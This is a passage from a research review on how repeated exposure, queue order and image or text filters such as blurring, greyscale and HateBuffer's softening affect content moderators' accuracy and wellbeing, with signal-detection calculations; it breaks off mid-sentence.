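Ordinary users show a mixed pattern over longer periods. Meerson, Koban and Matthes (2024), in *Too much of what?*, surveyed the same social media users twice. Those who saw hateful content more often were more likely to intervene, for example by replying to it. Desensitization appeared for rudeness. As Barr summarizes the results, people who saw more incivility gave less support to moderating it, but support for acting on intolerance and threats stayed strong however often people saw them. If moderators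 react similarly, exposure would have little effect on their decisions about flagrant cases and more on their decisions about borderline insults.

Some evidence supports the emotional part too. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* links hate speech to weaker brain responses to other people's suffering. But we can't tell from a weaker brain response whether someone would leave up a post that they should remove.

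None of these studies exposed participants to nearly as much material as a moderator sees. According to figures cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, or about 75 to 100 an hour. At that rate, a moderator would process eight posts in five or six minutes.

### The items that came before

Other items in the queue can also change a reviewer's decisions, even if the reviewer hasn't become emotionally numb. A shove looks milder right after a stabbing than after a series of cooking videos. Psychologists call this a contrast effect.

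The previous case can influence even experienced evaluators making high-stakes decisions. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* used data from admission and hiring interviews in which candidates were assigned to evaluators and time slots roughly at random. Candidates tended to get a worse assessment when they followed a strong candidate. An evaluator's successive votes had a negative correlation of up to 40 percent, and the effect distorted final decisions.

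Labeling work has similar problems, though the direction of the effect varies. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the preceding item could push the next score either up or down. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, in which a reviewer who has seen several violations in a row expects a harmless item next. A second opinion won't catch this error if both reviewers see the same items in the same order, so a platform that rechecks decisions should shuffle the items before the second review.

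Over hundreds of items, the mix of items people see can shift where they draw the line between categories. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students called a narrower range of dots blue.

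The same thing happened with less trivial judgments. In one experiment, participants looked at 800 computer-generated faces, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In another, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The researchers also tried to prevent the shift. In the dot task, they warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer. They told others to "be consistent" and paid some of that group for doing so. The shift occurred anyway. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes other findings suggesting that the shift depends on social context, so it may not carry over fully to a workplace with written rules and quality checks.

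Through a contrast effect, a queue full of extreme violence could make a reviewer more lenient toward ordinary violence even if the reviewer's emotional response hasn't weakened. To an observer, this would look the same as emotional numbness. Returning the queue to its normal mix could help distinguish the two, since a contrast effect should then fade, while numbness might last longer. A queue with few violations could instead make reviewers too strict, although people also tend to miss rare targets when searching for them, which is a problem for triage.

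### Drift over a shift or a career

Tiredness and habit can change a reviewer's decisions even when the material isn't upsetting. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), one reviewer checked 60 AI-generated advertisements, none containing violence or hate, for scenes that showed the product wrongly. The reviewer flagged 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21 percent in the next 20 and 12 percent in the last 20. The median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no such steady decline when the same reviewer saw the ads with an AI system's findings on the screen. Nobody knows how many of the flags were correct, and one person's results can't establish a general rate of decline.

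*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar tendency among programmers who review code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code. Across all reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65 percent became more lenient and 35 percent stricter. Better code could explain some of the rise, but changes in how much effort reviewers put into their comments suggested habit. So a moderator who removes less material after a year in the job hasn't necessarily become numb to it.

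Some changes in labels are noise. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators on four language tasks often contradicted their own earlier answers when they saw an item again. To separate noise from drift, researchers can hide repeated items in the queue and check whether the changes lean in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who labeled a rhetorical device in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" nearly balanced. The second used "annoying" for 5.6 percent of recent items in one batch and 10 percent in a later batch. The batches were labeled on different days, and neither showed a trend within it. A company that compared only this annotator's first and last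 weeks could mistake a change between two days for gradual drift.

No published study appears to have followed professional moderators' hit and false-alarm rates over a shift or a career to see whether exposure changes them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that published research using real moderators is scarce. Savio and colleagues tracked moderators' questionnaire scores but not the quality of their decisions. Cook and colleagues had experienced moderators judge posts with agreed answers, but reported results only for stress, fatigue and distress.

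People tend to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly, even when it is false. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, the closest experiment on professionals, found that encouraging moderators to think about accuracy when they saw a claim protected them against this. This suggests that how a moderator approaches an item can limit the effect of exposure. It doesn't show that a similar prompt would help with violence or hate, where the moderator judges severity rather than truth.

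Platforms probably already have data that could show how moderators' judgment changes over time. The platform that Revealing Reality studied rechecked about a tenth of its moderators' decisions, which would be enough to plot each moderator's errors against time in the job. The rechecks would need care, because quality reviewers see the same material and their judgment could shift in the same direction.

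### Two reviewers who miss the same violations

Suppose a reviewer at first catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly removes 20 percent of harmless items, but later catches only 80 percent of violations. A manager can't tell from that drop alone whether the reviewer has become numb or a new blur setting is hiding necessary details, but the percentage of harmless items wrongly removed can help distinguish the two.

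| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Numbing alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Lost detail | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lost detail, after the reviewer becomes stricter | 90% | 34% | 1.68 | −0.44 |

At the start, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Every item seems milder to a numbed reviewer, who therefore removes less of everything. This changes only the threshold, c. When detail is lost, d′ falls.

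Recalibration can return the numb reviewer to the starting rates. The reviewer who has lost detail can also catch 90 percent of violations again by removing more items, but would then wrongly remove 34 percent of harmless ones. In a queue of 1,000 items with 100 violations, that means about 130 more false removals than at the start.

Numbing may sometimes improve a reviewer's decisions. In the same queue, the numb reviewer misses 10 more violations but makes 90 fewer false removals. If the violations are child abuse material, the extra misses do far more harm than the false removals would have. A platform might prefer the numb reviewer's results for borderline insults, where the original threshold may have been too low.

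The dot experiments suggest that recalibration also takes more than a reminder, since neither instructions nor money kept people consistent. Examples with settled answers on both sides of the threshold seem more promising. The hate speech labelers in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* said examples in the instructions helped them with ambiguous cases.

The division in the table assumes that numbness makes all items seem milder by the same amount. If it also shrinks the differences between them, so that a threat and a tasteless joke feel equally dull, then d′ falls too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* provides slight evidence of this, since the mix of colors affected how similar people judged them to be, even when they weren't asked to categorize them. Numbness could therefore weaken reviewers' ability to tell items apart as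 well as shift their threshold, and recalibration might not restore that ability.

### Does shielding preserve a sense of severity?

If heavy exposure dulls a reviewer's sense of severity, shielding should help preserve it. A reviewer who opens 20 originals a day instead of 700 might still react to the last one much as a newcomer would.

The opposite worry is that shielding removes the reviewer's reference points. According to range-frequency theory, one of the models that predicted the color shift, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the mildest and most extreme items they have seen. If software blurs every severe image, the top of that range disappears, and a fistfight may become the worst thing the reviewer sees all week. The loss could be large because a few extreme types of content account for much of the range. Jiang and colleagues found that perceived severity rose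 exponentially from the mildest types to the worst.

At first, shielding probably leads reviewers to remove less. Participants in *HateBuffer* (2025), an experiment with text softening, rated comments as less severe when they used the tool, so a reviewer with an unchanged threshold would miss more violations. Over several weeks, the reviewer might adjust to the milder display and start removing more. If they then used the reveal control to open an original, it could look worse than it is. This sequence is speculative. No long-term experiment has tested it, and *HateBuffer* didn't directly measure desensitization.

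A company could test how repeated exposure changes judgment by randomly assigning new reviewers to shielded or original material for several months, with the same rules and quotas. Before they start and every few weeks afterwards, both groups would judge a small set of unshielded items with settled answers. They would also rate how upsetting and how severe each item was, so the company could track changes in accuracy, distress and perceived severity separately.

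If shielding preserves reviewers' sense of severity, the shielded group's threshold on these items should stay where it began while the other group's rises. If shielding deprives reviewers of reference points, the shielded group's threshold should drift, most likely toward removing more borderline items. A fall in d′ would suggest that shielded reviewers had stopped noticing, or never learned, the details that separate violations from harmless posts. Some of the shielded reviewers could also see a few unblurred examples each week, with the correct decisions attached. If their thresholds held steady while those of the other shielded reviewers drifted, the drift would probably be due to missing reference points, and a few unblurred examples might be enough to supply them.

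## Blurring, greyscale and other changes to images and video

Nobody has run an experiment that long, but several shorter ones have tested filters that change how a picture looks. Their results on accuracy are mostly consistent. A filter strong enough to hide distressing detail also hides evidence, unless the reviewer can turn it off. Results are mixed on whether filters make reviewers feel better, and the best-controlled experiment found no benefit.

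### How the filters work

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance r from the center gets a weight proportional to

exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where σ (sigma), a distance in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. At σ = 7, a pixel 7 pixels away counts 61 percent as much as the one at the center, and a pixel 14 pixels away counts 14 percent as much.

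Blurring removes fine detail first, and doubling σ can more than double the contrast lost. In a pattern of stripes that repeats every 50 pixels, σ = 7 leaves about 68 percent of the contrast between light and dark, and σ = 14 leaves about 21 percent. If the stripes repeat every 20 pixels, σ = 7 leaves only 9 percent and σ = 14 leaves almost none.

Because σ is measured in pixels, the same setting hides more in a small image than in a large one. A face 500 pixels wide is still easy to recognize at σ = 7, while a face 50 pixels wide may not be. This makes it hard to compare blur strengths between studies that used images of different sizes.

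Greyscale keeps each pixel's brightness and discards its color. The standard web filter calculates brightness as roughly 21 percent of the red value plus 72 percent of the green and 7 percent of the blue. Bright red therefore becomes dark, and blood can look like oil or mud. Shapes stay as sharp as before, so wounds and faces remain visible.

Cartoon filters remove texture but keep outlines. They often use a bilateral filter, which works like a Gaussian blur but gives less weight to pixels of a different color. It can therefore smooth areas of skin and blood without blending them together. The software may then draw dark lines along the edges. Newer filters use a neural network to redraw the whole picture as a cartoon, sketch or painting.

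In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested three controls for revealing blurred images, in a version of the experiment that Dang, Riedl and Lease had planned two years earlier. A slider changes the blur across the whole image. Clicking permanently uncovers a small region, and hovering uncovers one only while the pointer is over it.

Platforms have offered similar settings for years. Das and colleagues describe a Microsoft video moderation tool, released in January 2019, with black-and-white and adjustable blur options. That May, Facebook announced a preferences panel that let its moderators blur images and video or mute the sound. Chris Harrison, a psychologist on the company's resiliency team, said that protecting moderators "begins with giving them more control" over what they see.

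It is unclear how much moderators use these settings. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta gives little detail about how the settings work in practice. The paper cites a survey in which moderators' access to the settings varied, and other research in which moderators felt the tools stopped them from working accurately.

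### What reviewers can still recognize

Das and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person categorized nine images, of which three were sexual, three violent or gory, and three safe. One group saw the originals. Two groups saw a blur they couldn't remove, at σ = 7 or σ = 14, and three groups saw the stronger blur with one of the reveal controls.

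The fixed blur cut accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at σ = 7 and by 26.9 points at σ = 14. With reveal controls, accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with the originals for the slider, 1.6 points lower for clicking and 0.4 points higher for hovering. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the controls didn't significantly slow people down either.

This was an easy test because the researchers had removed ambiguous images and accuracy meant only choosing the right category. Strong blur would probably cause even more errors when a decision depends on a small detail.

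In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested filters on Google's own moderators in real review queues. The moderators reviewed original images for two weeks and then filtered images for another two. Seventy-six moderators got greyscale images and could switch the color back on, while thirty-seven got blurred images and could hover over them to see the original. Accuracy didn't change with greyscale, and with blur it differed by 0.3 points between the two periods (91.50 against 91.19 percent).

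The Google study's figures show no loss of accuracy from blurring, and its moderators could always lift the blur. The study therefore supports Das and colleagues' finding that reviewers stay accurate when they can restore the original, although they cite it as evidence for their other finding, that fixed blur reduces accuracy.

Even a fairly light blur seems to make people less accurate about what a video shows. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) split 280 online workers into seven groups of 40, each with a different interface. The workers watched ten car-crash clips and answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars. They averaged 22.38 correct answers with the original clips, 21.08 with greyscale, 18.0 with an 8-pixel blur on high-definition video, and 13.15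 with a cartoon filter.

Judging from the published averages and the spread of scores, the greyscale difference could easily be chance. The losses from blur and especially from the cartoon filter are too big to be easily explained by chance. Part of the cartoon loss may come from how the researchers made the clips. They write that they divided each video into 60 frames and redrew every frame. If so, a clip of 10 to 15 seconds would have only four to six frames a second, although they may have meant 60 frames per second.

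Lee and colleagues suspect that the online workers rushed, because the cartoon filter caused no loss in a smaller study in which nine people watched 20 clips a day for three days. But only three of the nine used the filter, so the loss among 40 online workers is better evidence. Rushing also fits poorly with the scores of people who saw the original clips, which were similar in both studies, at about 74 percent correct in the small one and 75 percent in the large one.

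Lewitzka and colleagues found that blurring images or showing them in greyscale made almost no difference to accuracy in a simulation of moderation work. They randomly assigned 309 online participants to see original, greyscale or blurred images, and asked them to judge 32 pictures under rules modeled on Facebook's. Of 14 pictures that clearly broke the rules, participants caught an average of 13.56 with originals, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale.

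The design made any difference unlikely to appear, though. The researchers chose these 14 pictures because more than 93 percent of pilot participants called them violations across the different formats. They also replaced pictures that people couldn't identify through the blur, or changed the blur level. After the experiment, they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14 or wrongly flagged any of eight neutral or ambiguous pictures. These two rules removed 55 of the 369 participants.

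The exclusions would have hidden the worst cases if blur had made some people miss violations. The exclusions also removed everyone who had a false alarm on any of the eight harmless pictures, so the remaining data can't give a meaningful d′. The accuracy score left out ten disputed pictures, such as one of a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound. Losing a detail to blur would matter most in pictures like these. Lewitzka and colleagues call the accuracy analysis exploratory, and it can't establish whether a blur like theirs is safe to use.

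The changes in accuracy, in percentage points compared with originals, were:

| Experiment | What people had to get right | Greyscale | Fixed blur | Blur with a reveal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine images on Mechanical Turk | The category of each image | Not tested | −11.5 at σ = 7, −26.9 at σ = 14 | −4.5 (slider), −1.6 (click), +0.4 (hover) |
| Google's review queues | Real moderation decisions | No change | Not tested | 0.3 apart |
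| Car-crash videos | Factual questions about each clip | −4.3 | −14.6 | Not tested |
| Simulation with 32 images | 14 clear violations | −0.9 | −0.8 | Not tested |

Greyscale seems safe for most decisions, except those that depend on color, such as whether a stain is blood. A fixed blur is much riskier. People stayed accurate in both experiments that tested a blur with a reveal control, but neither shows how much of the originals they uncovered. They could have stayed accurate by uncovering everything, in which case the blur would not have shielded them.

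### Do filters make the work less distressing?

Google's moderators filled in the PANAS mood questionnaire at the end of each two-week period. The average score for positive mood, on a scale from 10 to 50, rose from 24.1 to 28.7 with greyscale and fell from 30.35 to 22.84 with blur. Neither filter had a detectable effect on negative mood. Moderators said that greyscale reduced the impact of the images, while blur was frustrating to work with.

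The study had no control group that kept reviewing originals in the second period, so a change in the queue or the workplace could have affected the scores. The two groups also started more than six points apart. Unusually low scores tend to rise at the next measurement and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if nothing has changed, which would make greyscale look helpful and blur look harmful. This can't fully explain the results, because both groups moved past their combined starting average of about 26, but it may have exaggerated them.

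In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the group that hovered to reveal images reported the least emotional exhaustion. Eighteen percent of them agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40 percent of those who saw originals and 51 percent of those who had to click. Average exhaustion was significantly lower in the hover group than in the group that saw originals. The slider group reported significantly more positive mood than the group that saw originals, but negative mood did not differ between the group that saw originals and any of the groups with reveal controls.

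This is weak evidence about a real job, because people had seen only nine images and were guessing how they would feel doing the work every day. The published percentages fit groups of about 30 to 38 people, so 18 and 40 percent would be roughly 7 out of 38 and 12 out of 30. Das and colleagues also compared six interfaces on several measures of wellbeing, which makes a few significant results likely even if the interfaces don't differ.

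Das and colleagues recommend letting reviewers hover over a blurred image to reveal it, yet Google's moderators could do this and still disliked the blur. Hovering restored the original image in Google's version and uncovered only a small region at a time in Das and colleagues' version. The number of images probably matters more than this difference. Hovering over nine pictures is little trouble, but a moderator with hundreds of items a day has to do it repeatedly, often to find that the blur was covering something harmless.

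Lee and colleagues conclude that the cartoon filter significantly reduced negative emotions. They compared each group's feelings before and after the clips. Of ten negative emotions, six rose significantly among people who saw the originals, six with greyscale, five with blur and none with the cartoon filter. Inserting pleasant videos between the crashes also seemed to help, as only one negative emotion rose significantly.

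Those tests compare each group with itself, but the researchers needed to compare the groups with each other. Suppose distress rises by 0.5 points in one group and by 0.3 in another. The first rise may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the difference between them could be due to chance. The cartoon filter may well have helped, since it did better than the originals on most negative emotions. But people who saw the cartoons answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so they may have been calmer partly because they couldn't make out the crashes.

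Lewitzka and colleagues did compare randomly assigned groups directly. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after viewing the 32 pictures. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind on its own, so that the researchers could count these intrusions.

All three groups felt worse after the task, by about the same amount. Under the default statistical assumptions about how large an effect might be, the mood and anxiety data were about 17 to 25 times as likely if the filters had no effect as if they had one. The experiment could have missed a small benefit but should have detected a moderate one.

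Intrusions did not appear to fall either. People who saw blurred pictures had about 1.4 times as many intrusions as people who saw the originals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.12. Blur may have had no effect or may have increased intrusions, but it is unlikely to have reduced them by more than a few percent. The interval for greyscale was 0.75 to 1.69, so greyscale could have reduced intrusions by up to a quarter.

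In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as moderators at Facebook can. Seventy percent chose originals, and about half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who chose filters again didn't differ significantly from those who didn't in mood, anxiety or number of intrusions, but they found their intrusions more distressing, by about a third of a standard deviation.

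The second experiment is harder to interpret because people who are easily upset were probably more likely to choose a filter. They might have felt even worse viewing the originals, so the filter could have helped them without the comparison showing it. About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it made the images less impactful. Lewitzka and colleagues treat this as a mistaken belief, but the comparison can't show that these people were wrong about how the filter affected them. The randomized experiment gives a better reason to doubt that such filters help.

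### Why the results conflict

Participants' expectations could explain some of the positive findings. Google's moderators knew what the originals looked like and could probably guess what the greyscale was for. In several other studies, people rated both the original and the filtered picture, so they could easily guess which one they were supposed to find milder.

In one of those studies, *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images and Videos through Stylization* (Besançon, Semmo and colleagues, 2020), four surgeons, who were also co-authors, sorted surgical photographs processed with 13 filters by how much important information remained. Then 30 people without medical training rated how hard the photographs were to look at with some of the filters, mostly those the surgeons had ranked highest. All of those filters made the photographs easier to look at, and smoothing that preserved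 edges worked better than changing the colors.

Besançon and colleagues also found that changing an image's colors can destroy information. One filter shifted every hue by the same amount, which often turned blood and skin similar shades of green. The surgeons then had trouble matching what they saw to the anatomy.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. Each person saw five disturbing images, each with a different filter, described what was in them, and rated their feelings about the filtered images and the originals. A black-and-white drawing filter lowered negative feelings by about 30 percent, and 97 percent of people could still say what the picture showed. A full blur lowered negative feelings by 26 percent, but only 7 of the 107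 people could identify the content.

Those two percentages come from different pictures, so they can't show which filter reduces distress more. In a later part of the study, participants saw four other images in all five versions and rated how disturbing each version was. The drawing scored 1.98 on a five-point scale and the full blur scored 3.00. But participants could use the drawing to work out what the blur was hiding, which may have made the blurred version seem worse than it would have alone.

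Blur strength is another likely reason for the conflict. Lewitzka and colleagues kept their blur weak enough for people to identify every picture, and it didn't help. With the strong fixed blur on Mechanical Turk, only 19 percent of people expected to feel drained, about the same as with hovering, but accuracy was 27 points lower. A single fixed setting may not be able to hide enough of the gore to protect reviewers while leaving enough of the evidence for them to judge accurately.

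A reveal control could avoid this problem by starting with a strong blur and letting reviewers uncover only what they need to see to decide. The simulation doesn't rule this out, since its participants couldn't adjust the blur on individual pictures. The missing experiment would randomly assign people to see the originals, a fixed blur, or the same blur with a hover control. It would include hard cases, count intrusions over the following days, and keep everyone's mistakes in the accuracy results.

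### Filling in what the blur hides

People may also imagine what they can't see. A reviewer who sees the blurred shape of a person on the ground may picture a corpse, even if the person is asleep. In greyscale, they may mistake a spilled drink for blood. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that imagined details can feel real enough to upset people much as the original would. The effort of imagining them may also link the picture to more of a person's memories, so more things can later remind them of it.

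Their blur group rated its effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76 out of 4, and their greyscale group rated its effort to imagine the colors at 2.80. One journalist or investigator in the study by Sarridis and colleagues complained that filters sometimes "make you imagine whatever you want". Another, looking at an image redrawn as a painting, recognized an injured person and said the lack of clarity was part of what made it disturbing.

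This doesn't establish that imagination cancelled out the benefit of blurring. One group answered questions about details and the other about colors, so their scores aren't directly comparable. In the second experiment, people who had seen the originals also remembered the pictures more vividly than people who had chosen filters (3.23 against 2.84 out of 4). If imagination simply restored the missing detail, the gap should have been smaller.

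A simpler explanation is that people were reacting to what had happened in the picture. Someone who can tell through a blur that a man has been tortured already knows the most upsetting fact, so seeing less of his skin may not change much. The researchers didn't separately check whether their blur had made blood, wounds or facial expressions less noticeable.

Harmless pictures could help separate these explanations. If people imagine something worse than the truth, a blurred photograph of a sleeping man should upset them more than the clear version, and a caption saying he is asleep should remove the difference. If meaning matters most, the same blur should barely reduce distress at a picture of a real corpse, with or without a caption.

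People can also learn from the sound what a filter hides. One participant in the interviews by Lee and colleagues was still frightened by the filtered crash videos because "the sound remained", and suggested filtering out screams and crying babies. Muting the videos would remove those sounds, but it would also have removed the decisive sound in Janine's nail-gun video.

### Hiding only part of the picture

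Covering only the disturbing region should leave more evidence visible. In the study by Sarridis and colleagues, 96 percent of people could interpret a partly blurred image, mainly from the areas left clear. Partial blurring was also the filter they most wanted to use at work. They rated it 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for the drawing and 2.52 for the full blur.

The same people rated the partial blur as the most disturbing of the five filters. A clear face, room and pair of shoes around a blurred wound make it obvious that this was a real person. The professionals may have accepted this because they needed to see the surroundings. One participant who saw the drawing filter concluded that the people there were civilians because a bystander near a body was wearing flip-flops, which a full blur would probably have hidden.

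Partial blurring helps little when a moderator must judge the injury itself. Several participants suggested drawing only the disturbing region as a sketch, which would make the wound less graphic without hiding it completely. Nobody appears to have tested whether moderators make accurate decisions from such images.

Sarridis and colleagues propose one model to detect disturbing images and another to apply the filter. Partial blurring would also require software to locate the disturbing part of the image. If the software missed a wound, the reviewer would see it without warning, and if it misidentified a flag as blood, it might cover the only clue to who had posted the video.

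Generative AI can also replace the disturbing part with something else. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Regulates Emotional Response to Reduce Online Engagement* (2025) compared ways of making ordinary images less emotionally intense. Some adjusted color and brightness. Another used a diffusion model, the kind of AI that many image generators use, to change the content, such as someone's facial expression. Only the diffusion edits changed how viewers felt.

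The changes that worked are a serious problem for reviewers because they altered the evidence. If software replaces a frightened expression with a calm one, a moderator may mistake coercion for consent. The moderator would also see no sign of a convincing edit, whereas a blur shows where something is missing.

*ReVision* (2026) replaces unacceptable parts of AI-generated images, such as weapons or nudity, with the aim of making the forbidden content unrecognizable. Its developers tested whether people could still recognize that content, and with the original images, 35 students did so in 602 of 630 judgments. Such editing may be useful before a picture reaches the public, but a perfect edit would make a violating picture look acceptable to a moderator.

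Generated replacements are therefore a poor basis for a decision. They might still help with tasks that don't depend on the hidden details, such as sending an image to the right team, as long as the screen clearly marks what the software has changed.

### Investigators who need the original

In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, investigators described their own methods of limiting exposure, which included looking at thumbnails instead of full-size images, flipping pictures, turning off the sound and watching only short pieces of a video. A thumbnail hides fine detail much as blurring does, and opening it works as a reveal control.

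But sometimes they had to study the evidence closely and for longer. They then coped in other ways, such as pretending the events weren't real or concentrating on convicting the offender. Four said they shut down their emotions.

Masking seems to be rare in this work. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* surveyed 500 investigators and forensic examiners, and only 31 (6.3 percent) said they often masked some of the images. By comparison, 59 percent often tried not to focus on any image or video for too long, and 52 percent often took breaks from the material.

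People who masked images more often had about the same mental health as people who masked them less often. The correlations with depression and anxiety, with traumatic stress and with wellbeing were all between 0.02 and 0.06. People who took more breaks had slightly better wellbeing (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly less traumatic stress (−0.09).

These figures don't show that masking is useless. Few people in the survey used it regularly, and those who did may have been more distressed or had worse cases to begin with. The result for breaks has the same problem, since investigators with lighter workloads have more time to take them.

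Masking could fit this work better than a full blur, because software could cover the bodies while leaving the wallpaper, electrical sockets and food packets sharp for investigators trying to find a child. But a forensic examiner may have to describe the abuse itself to a court, and the mask would then hide what the examiner needs to see.

Most of the suggestions Sarridis and colleagues collected assume that someone will eventually open the original. Several participants wanted to see a filtered version first to prepare themselves. A fact-checker wanted filters on by default, with originals opened only for images that needed further investigation. This default would spare people the unfiltered versions of images that turn out to be irrelevant.

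Participants also suggested using filters after the first viewing. An investigator may return to the same image to write a report, brief a colleague or prepare for a trial. Often they only need to recognize which image it is, and a drawing or a small masked copy would be enough. Because the first judgment would still come from the original, filtering later viewings could reduce repeated exposure with little risk to accuracy. Nobody has measured whether it also reduces intrusions.

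## Masking and softening offensive text

Offensive text is harder to soften than offensive images. A filter can make a photograph easier to look at while leaving its subject recognizable, but a hateful comment upsets people mainly through its meaning, which a reviewer has to understand to judge the comment.

The wording itself has some effect. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, had people read aloud swear words, euphemisms for them and neutral words, and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. Swear words caused a stronger reaction than euphemisms for the same thing. The researchers suggest that people learn to associate the sound of a word with an emotion, so a different word for the same idea avoids the trigger.

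This result is the best argument for text softening, because software could remove the trigger and keep the idea. But the participants read individual words aloud, so the experiment can't show how much of a moderator's distress at a racist comment comes from the slur and how much from the racism.

### How HateBuffer changes a comment

*HateBuffer* is both a moderation tool and the main experiment on shielding text. One of its Korean comments reads, in translation, "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women". The tool covers the target, "women", with a gray box and changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". The reviewer can click on either to see the original wording, and can switch between up to three softened versions.

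The researchers prepared these versions in advance:

1. They chose comments from a dataset in which people had already marked the targets and the offensive phrases, and checked the marks themselves.
2. They asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for ten versions of each comment. It was to replace only the marked phrases with euphemisms and keep the meaning.
3. They used another model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They kept only versions whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.7. For embeddings a and b, cosine similarity is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when both point in the same direction.
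4. Two of the researchers picked the three remaining versions that best preserved the original meaning.

### What happened to mood, fatigue and speed

Eighty people, mostly in their twenties, took part in four groups of 20. Eleven had moderated an online community. Everyone judged the same 100 news comments, half hateful and half harmless. The control group saw the originals, with targets highlighted and offensive phrases underlined. A second group saw masked targets, a third saw softened phrases, and the fourth used the full system, with both changes and the reveal controls. The researchers also marked and reworded the harmless comments so that nobody could spot hate speech from the formatting.

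| | Control | Masked targets | Softened phrases | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, before and after (−24 to 24) | 12.0, 2.0 | 10.7, 2.7 | 10.4, 0.2 | 10.4, −0.3 |
| Fatigue, before and after (−28 to 54) | 2.6, 9.1 | 2.3, 6.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 3.8, 10.5 |
| Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
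| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Mood worsened and fatigue rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly afterwards. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a benefit of a few points, but that would not offset a fall in mood of about ten points.

The researchers suggest that softening made each comment less intense but kept people looking at it for longer. It added about five seconds per comment, which would add up to nearly an hour a day for a moderator reviewing 700 items. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the group with masked targets worked as fast as the control group and gave the lowest severity ratings, yet its mood and fatigue afterwards were not significantly better.

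The researchers also suggest that guessing at the hidden words took effort. Participants said they could often work out the target or the insult, much as people try to fill in a blurred picture. Another possible reason they felt bad is that they still understood they were reading hate.

Three-quarters of participants in the group that saw softened phrases agreed that softening protected their wellbeing, while 45 percent of the group with masked targets said the same about masking. In the full-system group, at least 80 percent found the reveal controls useful for making decisions, but only about a third thought the controls protected their wellbeing.

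### Did accuracy hold up?

The researchers conclude that *HateBuffer* did not compromise accuracy and slightly increased recall. The averages fit that description, but they leave out false removals.

Half the comments were hateful and half harmless, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless comments that people kept. The control group had an accuracy of 0.79 and a recall of 0.62, so it kept about 2 × 0.79 − 0.62 = 0.96 of the harmless comments and wrongly deleted about 4 percent. By the same calculation, people wrongly deleted about 4 percent with masked targets, 7 percent with softened phrases and 13 percent with the full system.

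People who used the full system deleted more of both the offensive and the inoffensive comments. Calculated from these rounded averages, d′ (discrimination) was about 2.1 in the control group and 1.7 with the full system, while c (the threshold for deleting) fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. The higher recall seems to come from the lower threshold rather than better discrimination. One participant who saw softened phrases said she had often deleted comments "based on imagining the worst-case scenario".

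Accuracy looks equal only because half the comments were hateful. If 100 of 1,000 comments broke the rules, reviewers working at the control group's rates would catch 62 violations and wrongly remove about 36 harmless comments. At the full system's rates, they would catch 71 and wrongly remove about 117, and accuracy would fall from about 93 to 85 percent.

All of these differences could still be due to chance, because people varied enormously. In the control group, one person caught 5 percent of the hateful comments and another caught 98 percent. With 20 people per group and a standard deviation near 0.28, the 95 percent margin on a difference in recall is

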